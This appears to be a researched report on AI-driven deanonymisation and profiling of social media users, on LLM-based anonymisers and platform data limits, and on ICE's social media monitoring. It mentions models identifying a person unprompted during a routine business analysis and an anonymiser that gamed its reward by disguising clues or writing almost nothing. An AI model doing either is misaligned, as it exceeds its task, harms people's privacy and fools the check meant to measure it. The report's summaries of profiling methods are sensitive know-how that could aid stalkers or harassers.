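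That conclusion is reasonable when matches are fairly common, but the evidence is too limited to support it when only one account in 10,000 has a match. For 90 percent of its matches to be right in that case, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one unmatched account in a million. The test had 5,000 unmatched accounts, so the calculation works only if the system made no such mistakes. Even then, the true error rate could still be about one in 1,700, in which case fewer than 2 percent of its matches would be right.

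How common matches are depends on who is searching. A company that wants to know which of its 200 employees wrote an anonymous review has few candidates and a good chance that the author is among them. A government with files on its whole population can also expect them to include most domestic critics, but it has to choose among millions of people. A stranger with a list of scraped profiles may have many candidates and no assurance that the right one is there.

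### Linking accounts in simulated protest movements

Anthropic tested models on a task closer to intelligence work, deciding which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belong to the same person. A model wrote all the posts, which came from two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The harder of the 200 tasks had sparser evidence. The models also had to sort people into targets of interest, their close associates and bystanders.

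The typical task contained about 37,000 words. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read them, and much longer to analyse them. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes and was also the most accurate model at linking accounts. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the people of interest hid more carefully.

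The accuracy results are weak evidence about real protesters. Anthropic found the simulated posts repetitive and unnatural, and regards the scores as a way to compare models. A model that writes fictional posts may also leave clues that are unusually easy for other models to connect, whereas real people share phones, abandon accounts and make jokes that only their friends understand. The speed advantage is more likely to apply to real posts, because a person takes about as long to read 37,000 words whether or not the posts are realistic.

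### Recognising a writer from one text

The four stages depend mostly on what people say about themselves. Newer models can sometimes name a writer from a single text, without searching.

Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper is a journalist with a great deal of published work, but Stevens (2026), a far more obscure writer, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that the model reliably recognised him too, even though it said it did not know who he was.

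A much larger test confirms that language models can identify anonymous writers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, yet the model named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it reported at least 25 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time.

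The method rarely works on writers unfamiliar to the model. Desai and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate its familiarity with various writers. It then identified fewer than 2 percent of the texts by writers it had rated as completely unfamiliar. Most people publish little under their own names, so they are much safer from this method than Piper is. But an analyst who has someone's Reddit username can search everything else the account has posted for clues to that person's identity.

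Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had far less success with news articles. Their agent, which used the older model GPT-4.1, never named the right author when it searched the web for possible authors and then compared writing styles. When the researchers supplied a database of journalists' earlier articles, its first guess was right 7.8 percent of the time.

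The model's age probably explains part of the difference, since Fable 5.2 is much newer and may recognize more writers. News articles are also hard to attribute because editors make journalists sound alike. Zhang and Zhang's agent did much better when it only had to decide whether one journalist had written an article. Given 500 of that journalist's earlier articles, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. An employer who already suspects someone therefore has an easier task than one with no suspect.

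### Who could use these methods

Police could use deanonymisation to find the person behind a death threat or an account that trades images of child abuse. They can often legally require a platform to hand over a user's details, so a model helps most when the platform is abroad, responds slowly or keeps no useful records. Victims of anonymous harassment might also want to know who is responsible, especially if the police show no interest.

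Lermen and colleagues warn that repressive states could use the same methods to find dissidents and journalists. A state that wants to frighten people out of criticising it may not care much about precision, because questioning a few innocent people along with the real author may even add to the fear.

These methods may add most to what private individuals can find out about others, since they can't demand records from a platform and used to have only their own spare time to search. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer or university. It produced profiles that were more than 90 percent accurate, in under ten minutes and for less than $3 each. They list harassment and phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts, among the likely motives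 for such profiling.

A stalker often knows the victim's name and wants to find a hidden account, so the search runs in the same direction as the LinkedIn test. A former partner may also know details such as a sister's illness or the name of a childhood dog, and can use them to confirm a match that a stranger could only guess at.

Fraudsters can tolerate many wrong matches, because each message costs almost nothing to send and a wrongly matched recipient will probably ignore it. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents gathered public information about people and used it to write personalized phishing emails. Recipients clicked the links in these emails about as often as those in emails written by human experts.

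Once an account holder's name is known, an AI agent can find out much more about them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, had agents answer intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. They also wrote dossiers for the volunteers to check. In one, an agent revealed an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. In another, an agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name.

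爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, says the agents investigated about 140 people, 89 of whom read their dossiers in full. Those 89 rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27 percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. Volunteers may guard their privacy less than most people, and those who finished and rated a long dossier may have had more interesting ones. Each dossier cost about $100, which someone with a grudge could easily afford, though it would be expensive for a mass mailing.

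A model may even identify someone when the user hasn't asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented ten-row tables, one of them anonymous, with one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews spend more money. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. Real data would be harder to match than tables this small, but an analyst could still end up with a customer's name in a report without meaning to.

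### When the match is wrong

Piper also tested writing by friends who publish little under their own names. Claude did not identify them, but it sometimes named other people from the same circle. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the channel. It guessed that a second friend's writing was by yet another friend. Piper attributes this to friends picking up one another's writing habits.

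Mistakes like these are dangerous because they look plausible. An investigator could usually dismiss a random wrong name easily, since the person might live in another country or work in an unrelated field. But someone from the author's circle fits many of the same clues, and an investigator who checks may find that this person does know the right people and hold similar opinions. People who write a lot in public may be especially at risk of being blamed for a quieter friend's anonymous posts, because the model has learned their style.

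The model's explanation may not reveal a mistaken identification. Piper found that Claude's explanations were often nonsense even when it identified her correctly. One explanation was that people in the effective altruism movement famously love a film she had reviewed. An investigator could mistake such an explanation for evidence.

A person wrongly named as an account's owner may have no good way to answer, because they can't prove that they don't own it. An employer who suspects a worker of writing an anonymous complaint may decline to renew the contract without ever mentioning the suspicion. Police can ask the platform for records before they act, which should reveal a wrong name. A harasser can't get those records, and may publish the person's name and address the same day.

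## Protecting posts by rewriting text and limiting access to data

There are two technical ways to interrupt the monitoring chain. A writer can remove the clues from a post before publishing it, and a platform can make posts harder to collect in bulk.

### How a language model anonymises text

Ordinary anonymising software masks names, addresses and phone numbers but misses clues that a reader has to interpret. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see "this left shark thing" after their final exams. The phrase refers to the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so it reveals where the writer lived without naming a place.

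Their method runs two models in a loop. The first infers whatever it can about the writer from the text and gives its reasons. The second rewrites the passages that led to those inferences, deleting clues or making them vaguer. The first model then tries again on the new version. The loop ends when the first model can no longer infer anything or after a fixed number of rounds.

For the invented writer near Clark Park, the first round might change "Bus to Baltimore" to "Going away." The first model could still infer Philadelphia from the trolley tunnel and "jawn," so the next round might replace them with "train" and "package," leaving text that would fit many cities.

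Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the labelled attributes correctly from the original comments, and 66.3 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. After five rounds of the loop, it got 41.6 percent right. The loop worked best on the most revealing locations. After three rounds, GPT-4 still named the right country 46 percent of the time, but the right city only 1.3 percent.

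This result depends on the inferences. Five rewrites by GPT-4 without access to them protected the comments less than two rounds of the full loop did.

Fifty people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the rewriting preserved the meaning of synthetic posts. Their ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, gave the loop a score of 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool scored 0.47 and also protected writers less well.

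### What privacy costs in meaning

Using a commercial model to rewrite posts means sending private text to the company that runs it. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on the user's own device. They rewarded the model for hiding personal attributes while keeping the text's meaning.

The reward needed careful design. When the researchers penalised only correct guesses by the attacking model, their model learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacking model still guessed correctly. Without a minimum length, their model learned to protect privacy by writing almost nothing.

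They tested the result on synthetic comments, with another language model as both attacker and judge of meaning:

| Version of the text | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 61% | 0.94 |
| Staab and colleagues' loop, run with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

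The most private version may be acceptable to someone who only wants to vent about work, but it would be a poor choice for someone asking for medical advice, because the answer depends on the details.

Hiding age, city and income also doesn't guarantee that nobody can find the writer, because an unusual project or hobby can be enough. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, therefore tested whether attackers could still put a name to the text. They took 53 real interviews whose speakers an AI agent had already identified, anonymised them in several ways, and had three models search the web for the speakers:

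| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One request to a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One request to a model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own system | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

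AURA first uses a model to search the web and find which details could identify a particular person. It then blanks out the risky passages, writes several sets of replacements and picks the version that reveals least. When the researchers limited AURA to the eight attributes in Staab and colleagues' method, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 speakers, so most of the improvement in privacy seems to come from working out which details to hide.

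In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with synthetic texts based on US census data. They counted a person as identifiable if an attacker could recover something like a phone number, or enough other facts to narrow the person down to fewer than five people. When the texts stated the facts plainly and Staab and colleagues' loop had a full list of what to hide, 2 percent of people remained identifiable. With only five of the 15 kinds of detail on the list, 44 percent did. With the general list from a standard masking tool, 56 percent did. Ordinary users are probably closer to the last two cases, since few people know which of their details are rare.

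### Writing style, old posts and friends' posts

Staab and colleagues left writing style out of their study. Rewriting can disguise style, but a general paraphrase disguises it only partly. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite other texts to suppress those habits. Before the rewriting, a program that identified ten bloggers by their writing scored 66 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its score fell to 26 after the rewriting, compared with 37 after a plain paraphrase.

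In a second test, on nine people's online reviews, the score fell from 77 to 21. It rose to 35 when the attacker could train on rewritten reviews, so the rewriting had preserved some of each author's style or usual subject matter. Random guessing among nine people would score roughly 10. Neither test shows how well the method would hide one person among thousands.

Subject matter is harder to disguise than style. *ECHO* (2026) tested an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. The right paper was among the attack's ten best guesses for 63.4 percent of the reviews. This fell to 49.7 percent after a model rewrote the reviews into neutral academic English, compared with 5.3 percent by chance. Rewriting cut the information available from style by more than half but hardly changed the information available from content.

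Disguising a writer's style also makes the writing less distinctive, and scores for how well a rewrite preserves meaning don't measure that loss. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that personal stories become more alike in style after a language model rewrites them. Someone who enjoys writing and has few readers may reasonably decide to keep their own style and accept a higher risk of being identified.

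Rewriting new posts does not protect old ones. Someone who starts being careful today may have ten years of careless comments under the same username. Opening a new account may not be enough, because language models can often match a person's newer posts to their older ones. Deleting old posts helps against anyone who has not collected them yet, but it does not remove existing copies. The Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' study, for example, were already in several large public collections.

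A writer also cannot change what other people post. The Clark Park writer may delete "Baltimore," but the cousin can still publish a wedding photograph with the writer's name on it. Even without a photograph, knowing who talks to whom can reveal a location, and older geolocation programs used networks of mentions in this way.

### Limits on bulk access

To compare a text with many possible authors, an attacker needs a collection of their writing. Zhang and Zhang measured how much such a collection helps with news articles. When their agent had to search the web for 20 possible authors, its list included the right one for 1.2 percent of articles. When it had a database of journalists' earlier work, the figure was 78.1 percent. A platform that makes such databases harder to build could protect many people at once, including those who don't know that anonymisers exist.

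Software can collect posts through a programming interface, which a platform provides for automated requests, or by scraping, which copies pages as a browser would display them. The platform has more control over the interface. Under X's *Developer Policy*, developers must describe what they plan to do, get approval and stay within rate limits, which cap how much they can request in a given time. Without permission, they may not give any one organisation the identification numbers of more than 1.5 million posts in 30 days. They must also delete stored copies of posts that users have removed.

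X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits using its data for surveillance, including investigating users and monitoring protests. Developers may not infer a user's politics, religion, health or "alleged or actual commission of a crime." Home location is not on that list, although the surveillance ban would cover many reasons for inferring it. Developers may analyze aggregate data if they store no personal data and follow the other rules, so a flood map can still be acceptable.

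X also restricts developers from matching its accounts to people elsewhere, because it wants users to feel comfortable using a pseudonym. Without a user's consent, a developer may match records using only public data or information the user provided. But public data includes posts and profiles, which language models use to deanonymise people. The main protection is therefore a vaguer rule against making connections that would surprise the user.

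### Geofeedia and the ways around the rules

The best-known enforcement of such rules came in 2016. Roth's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* recounts that the ACLU found police were using a tool called Geofeedia to track police-brutality protesters on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. The platforms then cut off Geofeedia's access to their data.

Silicon UK quoted a Twitter vice president, Chris Moody, who called using the company's data to track or profile protesters "absolutely unacceptable and prohibited" and said Twitter's policies on this were long-standing. If so, they had not stopped Geofeedia, and an outside group had to expose what police were doing. In 2017, Facebook and Instagram added an explicit ban on using their data for surveillance tools, and the developer terms of their owner, Meta, still contain one.

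Demand for such tools continued after the cut-off ended one company's access. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a reseller of government technology to buy access to Zignal Labs, a service that advertises the ability to analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. The purchase alone doesn't prove that anyone broke a social media platform's rules, but each additional company between the platform and the final user makes those rules harder to enforce. The platform may have approved a product for tracking comments about a brand, but the final user can also use it to monitor discussion of a protest.

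Data resellers can also have looser terms than the platform. Glama's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a service that supplies data from X, forbids surveillance by police, intelligence agencies and the military only when it lacks "proper legal authorization," an exception that X's own ban doesn't include. The policy also prohibits customers from collecting or redistributing data in ways that violate X's terms, so they face two different standards.

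Scrapers avoid the approval process. X's *Developer Agreement* requires developers to use only the official interface, but a scraper may never have registered as a developer. A platform can require people to log in and block accounts that read implausibly fast. If it limited each account to 1,000 posts a day, collecting 10 million posts in a day would take 10,000 accounts, which is expensive and fairly conspicuous. A single account could still collect one person's 800 posts in less than a day. Such limits make mass searches much harder but hardly affect a stalker or an investigator who already has a username.

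Lermen and colleagues recommend rate limits on access to user data, detection of automated scraping and restrictions on bulk exports. They also advise platforms to assume that others can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, and to consider this when deciding who gets data. They did not test how much any of these measures would help. Their results suggest that the measures would help mainly by keeping people's posts out of collections. Matching worked somewhat better when there were fewer candidates, so a small collection does not protect the people whose posts are already in it.

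### Showing people what a model can infer

Rewriting only helps people who know that their posts reveal something. In *The Neighborhood*, presented at a 2026 conference on social media research, Yu, Símon and Wilson tried to teach people this by demonstration. They built a small imitation social network, filled it with AI-written users and posts, and told participants they were trying out a new platform. Participants each created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking posts and following accounts.

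The researchers then revealed that a language model could profile people from this activity, and offered each of the 262 participants a report on themselves, which 218 accepted. GPT-4o's inferences matched the gender participants had given the recruitment service 78 percent of the time and the age they had given 43 percent of the time. Participants also gave its guesses about their region fairly good ratings, but some had typed their region into their profile.

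Yu and colleagues describe the predictions as highly accurate, which seems generous for age. Still, the model used only a few minutes of activity, and nearly all the participants had described themselves as at least somewhat protective of their data. Some were impressed by the results and others were "freaked out." Several were pleased that the model had underestimated their age.

After the experiment, 56.7 percent of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online. This is weak evidence that the demonstration works, because people who have just seen a report about themselves may say this and change nothing, and the researchers did not follow up. The study also had no comparison group that only read a warning, so the simulation may have been little more effective than a written warning.

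### Who has to do the work

Anonymisers and privacy lessons make the people being watched responsible for preventing surveillance. They must guess what an unknown analyst will look for, check every post and persuade friends to be careful too, and one mistake is enough to expose them. People with little time or technical confidence will probably do this least well, and some of them, such as refugees and victims of stalking, have the most to lose.

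Platforms could help people rewrite their posts. Staab and colleagues suggest that software could warn people before they publish a revealing comment and offer an alternative, at a cost of less than four cents per comment for each round with GPT-4. The writer, who knows whether the detail matters, would still make the decision.

Removing identifying details from a post often makes it less useful. The earthquake survivor who wrote about leaving Antakya for a brother's home in Mersin could have posted "I'm safe with family" instead. That would have revealed much less, but it would have been useless to a cousin trying to find them or an agency estimating how many people had reached Mersin. Lermen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the text that exposes people is also what makes online communities worth joining. Rewriting is therefore best suited to posts whose value doesn't depend on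 who or where the writer is, such as an account of an abusive marriage or a complaint about an employer.

Limits on bulk access avoid much of this problem, because people can still read and answer posts as usual. But they hinder researchers who map disasters or study the platforms. X has separate terms for researchers who obtain access under EU law, but elsewhere it can largely decide who may study it. The limits also do not restrict the platform's own use of the posts. X forbids developers to train large AI models on its content, with an exception for Grok, the model made by its sister company xAI.

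A ban on surveillance could weaken security because police may miss a publicly posted threat. This is a real drawback when nobody reports the post. Police who already have a suspect lose less, because they can still ask the platform for the account's records.

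## US immigration enforcement: how it monitors posts and what follows

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays a contractor to monitor social media posts about the agency. ICE says it wants to find threats against its officers, but in its contract documents it also asks for a running count of criticism. Those documents and later press investigations show the steps that can lead from the first search for posts to a visit from an agent.

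Two units of ICE, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), monitor social media posts. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) conducts ICE's criminal investigations. The Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) investigates misconduct by ICE employees and deals with threats against them.

### What ICE asked contractors to watch

ICE was already paying for online threat monitoring when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The contract, recorded in HigherGov's *70CMSW20C00000001*, was due to end that March, but ICE extended it to September and raised its potential value by 10 percent, to about $6 million. According to Sweetspot's *Threat Risk & Monitoring Services*, ICE was also seeking a replacement and asked companies to reply by January 6, two weeks before the inauguration.

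In its objectives for the new service, ICE said that threats had increased over the previous two years and had spread from online posts to physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. It wanted protection for at least 12 senior leaders, for its workforce and buildings in general, and for particular employees or operations when OPR asked.

Part of the contractor's job is to make it harder to dox senior leaders, which means publishing their private details to expose them to harassment. Each month, the contractor looks for addresses, phone numbers and other personal details of the leaders and their families so that ICE can try to remove this information from the internet.

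The rest of the contractor's job is to monitor the public. ICE wanted it to link a user's accounts, write psychological profiles, recover deleted messages and find a specific location for anyone who made a threat, even without location tags. ICE also wanted to know which websites people had visited before making a threat. But the contractor was not allowed to enter restricted sites, get around access controls, contact the people it was watching or impersonate a real person. To learn someone's browsing history within those limits, it would probably have to buy the data.

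The contractor also had to report the "total number of negative references to ICE," alongside the number of threats. Reports were due every day by 11 a.m., even when there was nothing to report.

ICE kept most of this in the work statement it finished in May 2025. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'* (2026), an investigation with a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the statement covers Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The contractor was to rate posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the contractor was also to track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

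A work statement is better evidence of what an agency wanted than of what it got. Some of ICE's requirements look copied from older documents. For example, the earlier objectives required monitoring of Vine and StumbleUpon, which had both closed years before. A contractor may also never have produced a useful psychological profile, even though the statement required one.

In September 2025, ICE chose Amivero, a small company in Virginia, from 16 bidders. The order is worth up to $8,186,089 over three years, and ICE had committed $3.4 million of that by December 2026. Contract data show an average of 15 full-time staff on the work.

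### From a post to a dossier

In August 2025, ICE published a privacy impact assessment, which federal agencies must write before they collect personal information in a new way. It authorises two ICE units, HSI and OPR, to monitor public posts continuously, take screenshots and write daily intelligence reports. According to the assessment, all the tools they use for this monitoring search by "threat-based keywords." Keyword filtering is an older method with long-standing weaknesses, though a contractor may use newer software to sort the results.

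Suppose someone posts, "ICE took my neighbour this morning. Those agents should be ashamed, and somebody should find out who they are." A keyword search might return the post because it contains "find out who they are." The contractor would rate it negative and could add it to the day's count of negative references without needing the writer's name.

The contractor then has to decide whether the post is a threat. In its earlier objectives, ICE told analysts to look through the writer's previous posts for weapons, violent acts and "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies. An analyst would probably stop there if they thought the post was a demand for accountability, but might investigate further if they saw it as an invitation to dox the agents.

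If the contractor treats the post as a threat, it has 24 hours to produce a report on the writer. Under the objectives, the report should include the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history, where available. If the contractor can't fully identify the writer, it should supply partial information, such as a possible city, school or relatives.

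The partial reports are risky because a possible relative may have nothing to do with the post. The contractor must summarise how it identified the person, which reduces this risk by letting an ICE employee check the weakest step before anyone visits a home.

People whose posts ICE collects receive no direct notice. According to the assessment, they can avoid collection only "by not posting material online or limiting access" to their posts. OPR may also run searches on particular members of the public, so collection doesn't always begin with a keyword.

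A Wall Street Journal investigation of August 3, 2026, which YAC News summarises, found that OPR's contractors were routinely preparing dossiers and daily reports on people they had flagged, with much the same personal details that ICE had asked for. The investigation drew on federal documents, contractors and former HSI agents.

Software must select most of what these contractors see. If all 15 of Amivero's staff read one post a minute for eight hours, they would get through 7,200 a day, and the nine platforms carry far more. For most people who post about ICE, the choice of search terms therefore matters more than the contractors' judgment.

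### The commercial tools

ICE also buys monitoring software directly. Vendors' descriptions of these products can be more impressive than anything the government's documents establish.

HSI obtained its licences for Zignal Labs, the bulk analysis service that ICE bought through a reseller, under a five-year, $5.7 million contract, according to Neowin's *ICE now using AI software*. DHS first bought the product for the Secret Service in 2019. A federal contract forecast reproduced in HigherGov's *Zignal* says HSI needed Zignal's "advanced AI/ML capabilities" to improve the accuracy of open-source research and location data. AI/ML (artificial intelligence and machine learning) could mean anything from a simple text classifier to a large language model. The forecast gives no measure of how accurate the research was before or how much Zignal would improve it.

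ShadowDragon's SocialNet helps investigators find the accounts connected to a person. ICE's *Statement of Work for ShadowDragon SocialNet through Maltego* (2023) shows that the agency planned to install it on HSI laptops through Maltego, a program that charts connections between people and accounts. ICE's *Statement of Need for Shadow Dragon 01 Monitor* (2023) shows that HSI wanted a second ShadowDragon product, which monitors the internet and private threat databases, and proposed to buy it without inviting competing bids. Neither document establishes how often the products identify the right person.

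Hopkins (2026), in *WARNING*, a newsletter strongly opposed to ICE's monitoring, says ShadowDragon promises in a demonstration that its tool will give immediate results from an email address, alias, name or phone number. Sales demonstrations normally use cases that work, so this one is weak evidence of how well the tool works for someone with a common name or an old phone number. Hopkins also says Penlink, another supplier, combines social media with location data and can build a "day in the life" profile of a target.

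Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that inspects people at the border, uses Babel Street's product to gather social media and other public material about particular travellers, according to Immigration Impact. Its AI translates text, detects text and recognises images, and an officer reviews the results.

ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025) argues that combining these products is the larger danger, because systems built by Palantir can now store posts alongside location and biometric records. This seems right for a person who has already attracted attention. An analyst who finds an angry post may need only a few more searches to find out where its author lives and what car they drive.

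### Where DHS documents a language model

Federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI. DHS released its 2025 inventory in January 2026. It listed more than 200 active uses, 37 percent more than the previous July. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had added 25.

The documents distinguish language models from other AI better than the vendors do:

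| System | What it does | AI that the documents describe |
|---|---|---|
| Tip processing, ICE | Summarises tips sent in by the public and suggests a category | Large language model |
| ELITE, ICE | Extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants | Generative AI |
| NexisXplore, CBP | Searches social media and other public sources for travellers | Language processing, translation and image recognition |
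| Babel, CBP | Gathers and analyses public material about travellers | Translation, text detection and image recognition |
| Zignal, HSI | Analyses public posts in bulk | "AI/ML," type not specified |

The clearest case is DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Since May 2025, ICE has used commercial language models, supplied through Palantir, to write a short English summary of each web tip. The models also recommend a category from a fixed list, which helps staff find urgent tips faster. The system can affect someone who has never posted anything, because the tip comes from another person. A mistaken summary of a tip written in Spanish or Arabic could also mislead an analyst who cannot read the original.

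According to DHS's descriptions, neither that system nor ELITE reads social media directly. The inventory supports the claim that ICE uses language models in enforcement, but it does not show that ICE uses them to decide which posts about the agency are threats.

A gap in the inventory is weak evidence that no such model exists. The Government Accountability Office found in an earlier review that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* reports that DHS removed some programs after deciding they were not AI, and suggests that programs listed as retired may still be running. A supplier could also add a language model to a product ICE already owns, and the annual inventory might not mention it for months.

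### How DHS decides which tools need safeguards

Federal rules require extra safeguards when a use of AI is "high-impact", meaning its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS put 51 active uses in this category. It presumed that another 46 were high-impact but then decided they were not.

ELITE is one of the 46. DHS reasons that the tool only standardises addresses and that the address isn't a principal basis for a decision about anyone. An address does not make somebody deportable, but DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* also says the tool gives deportation officers "higher-quality leads," and a wrong address can send them to another family's home.

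Just Security objects to the same reasoning even when a person supervises the tool, because the tool's output may still enter an investigation. Human review helps if the reviewer checks the original record. It helps a person less if the software moved their record to the front of the queue, because the reviewer may never see the cases further back.

DHS treats CBP's social media search as high-impact. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* gives January 1, 2025 as the date the system went into operation. A year later, pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review and operator training were all still in progress. The entry also lists the system as not involving personally identifiable information, although its purpose includes finding a person's unknown phone numbers and email addresses. DHS says an officer reviews every result and that people can appeal.

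Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements for high-impact tools or stop using them. Even if an agency fully complied, the public would not learn how accurate its tools are. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that an earlier inventory included performance information for only 16 percent of contractor-built uses.

### Subpoenas and visits

If ICE does not know who runs an account, it can demand the owner's details from the platform with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records. The federal government has done this in hundreds of cases involving social media users, according to the Monitor. In February 2026, The New York Times' *Homeland Security Wants Social Media Sites to Expose Anti-ICE Accounts* drew attention to the practice.

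Because it can demand these records, ICE has less need than a stalker to deanonymise accounts with a language model.

OPR agents have followed critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station, according to YAC News. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, at the polling station where she was working. Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, says they gave her a written warning about a post that named Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to delete the post and sign the notice, and she refused.

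DHS later alleged that Gonyea had published Ross's home address. She denies it and has filed a public records request for the evidence behind the warning. Naming an officer lets the public discuss what a government employee did at work, but publishing a home address can help someone attack the officer there. A screenshot of the post should show whether it included the address, and ICE pays its contractors to collect screenshots, among other work.

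Prosecutors have reportedly not charged Gonyea. The visit may still have been justified, because police sometimes warn people to prevent a crime. But a person who is warned but not charged gets no trial at which to challenge the evidence.

Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that her clients had said rude things about ICE but "nothing that comes close to true threats." People who made clear threats may need a criminal defence lawyer instead, so Regan would be less likely to meet them. Her cases show that the program investigates some people who only criticised ICE, but not what proportion of those investigated they make up.

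### DHS's case for monitoring

DHS says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence. It reports that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have increased by 1,300 percent, attacks with vehicles by 3,200 percent and death threats by 8,000 percent. It says the subpoenas came from investigations into threats against officers and doxxing, and it calls the allegation that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE." It also denies conducting mass surveillance and says it respects civil liberties when it uses technology to investigate crime.

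The argument for monitoring posts for threats is serious. Threats against public employees are crimes, and someone planning an attack may announce it in public. An agency that ignored an open threat and then lost an officer would face justified criticism. The January 2025 request to companies shows that concern about threats did not begin with the current administration's critics.

The percentages are hard to assess because DHS would not give the Monitor the annual number of death threats. An 8,000 percent increase means 81 times as many threats, which could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Those totals would justify very different programs. More officers in public, more reporting or a change in what counts as a threat could also raise the figure, so the increase may not all reflect greater danger.

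The stronger objection is that DHS's argument supports only part of what ICE requested, because finding threats does not require a daily count of negative references. ICE could argue that rising hostility gives early warning of violence, much as aid agencies hope that the tone of posts can warn of displacement. It could test this by checking whether the count rose before past attacks and how often it rose when no attack followed.

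Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer who also served under President Biden, told the Monitor that threats to officers do not justify "wholesale monitoring and collection of personal information." Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) went further, saying in a passage quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'* that ICE appears to be using threats as "an excuse to go after people" whose opinions it dislikes. Scott's objection depends on ICE's motive, which is much harder to establish from contract documents, while Callahan's holds even if every official involved is sincere.

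### Deportation leads

ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025), a separate draft published in October, proposes using social media to find people the agency wants to deport. At least 28 contractors would work at centres in Vermont and California, and the California centre would operate around the clock. They would have up to $1.1 million a year for additional databases and search tools.

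These analysts usually start with a name. They would search posts, photographs, commercial databases and police records for an address, a vehicle or a workplace. If that failed, ICE could ask them to look for the person's relatives, friends and co-workers, whose posts might lead to someone who has never used social media.

The draft sets deadlines by priority. Analysts would have 30 minutes to develop a lead on a suspected terrorist or an escaped prisoner, and eight hours for someone with a minor conviction or only a significant record of arrests. ICE would accept a contractor that met the deadlines in 75 percent of cases. Federal staff would review each lead for accuracy before sending it to a field office.

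Each analyst would also have to refer at least 35 percent of assigned cases per month. This could encourage an analyst who is short of the target to pass on a doubtful address, but the incentive is weaker because a case also counts towards the target when the analyst finds that the person has died, left the country or gone to prison.

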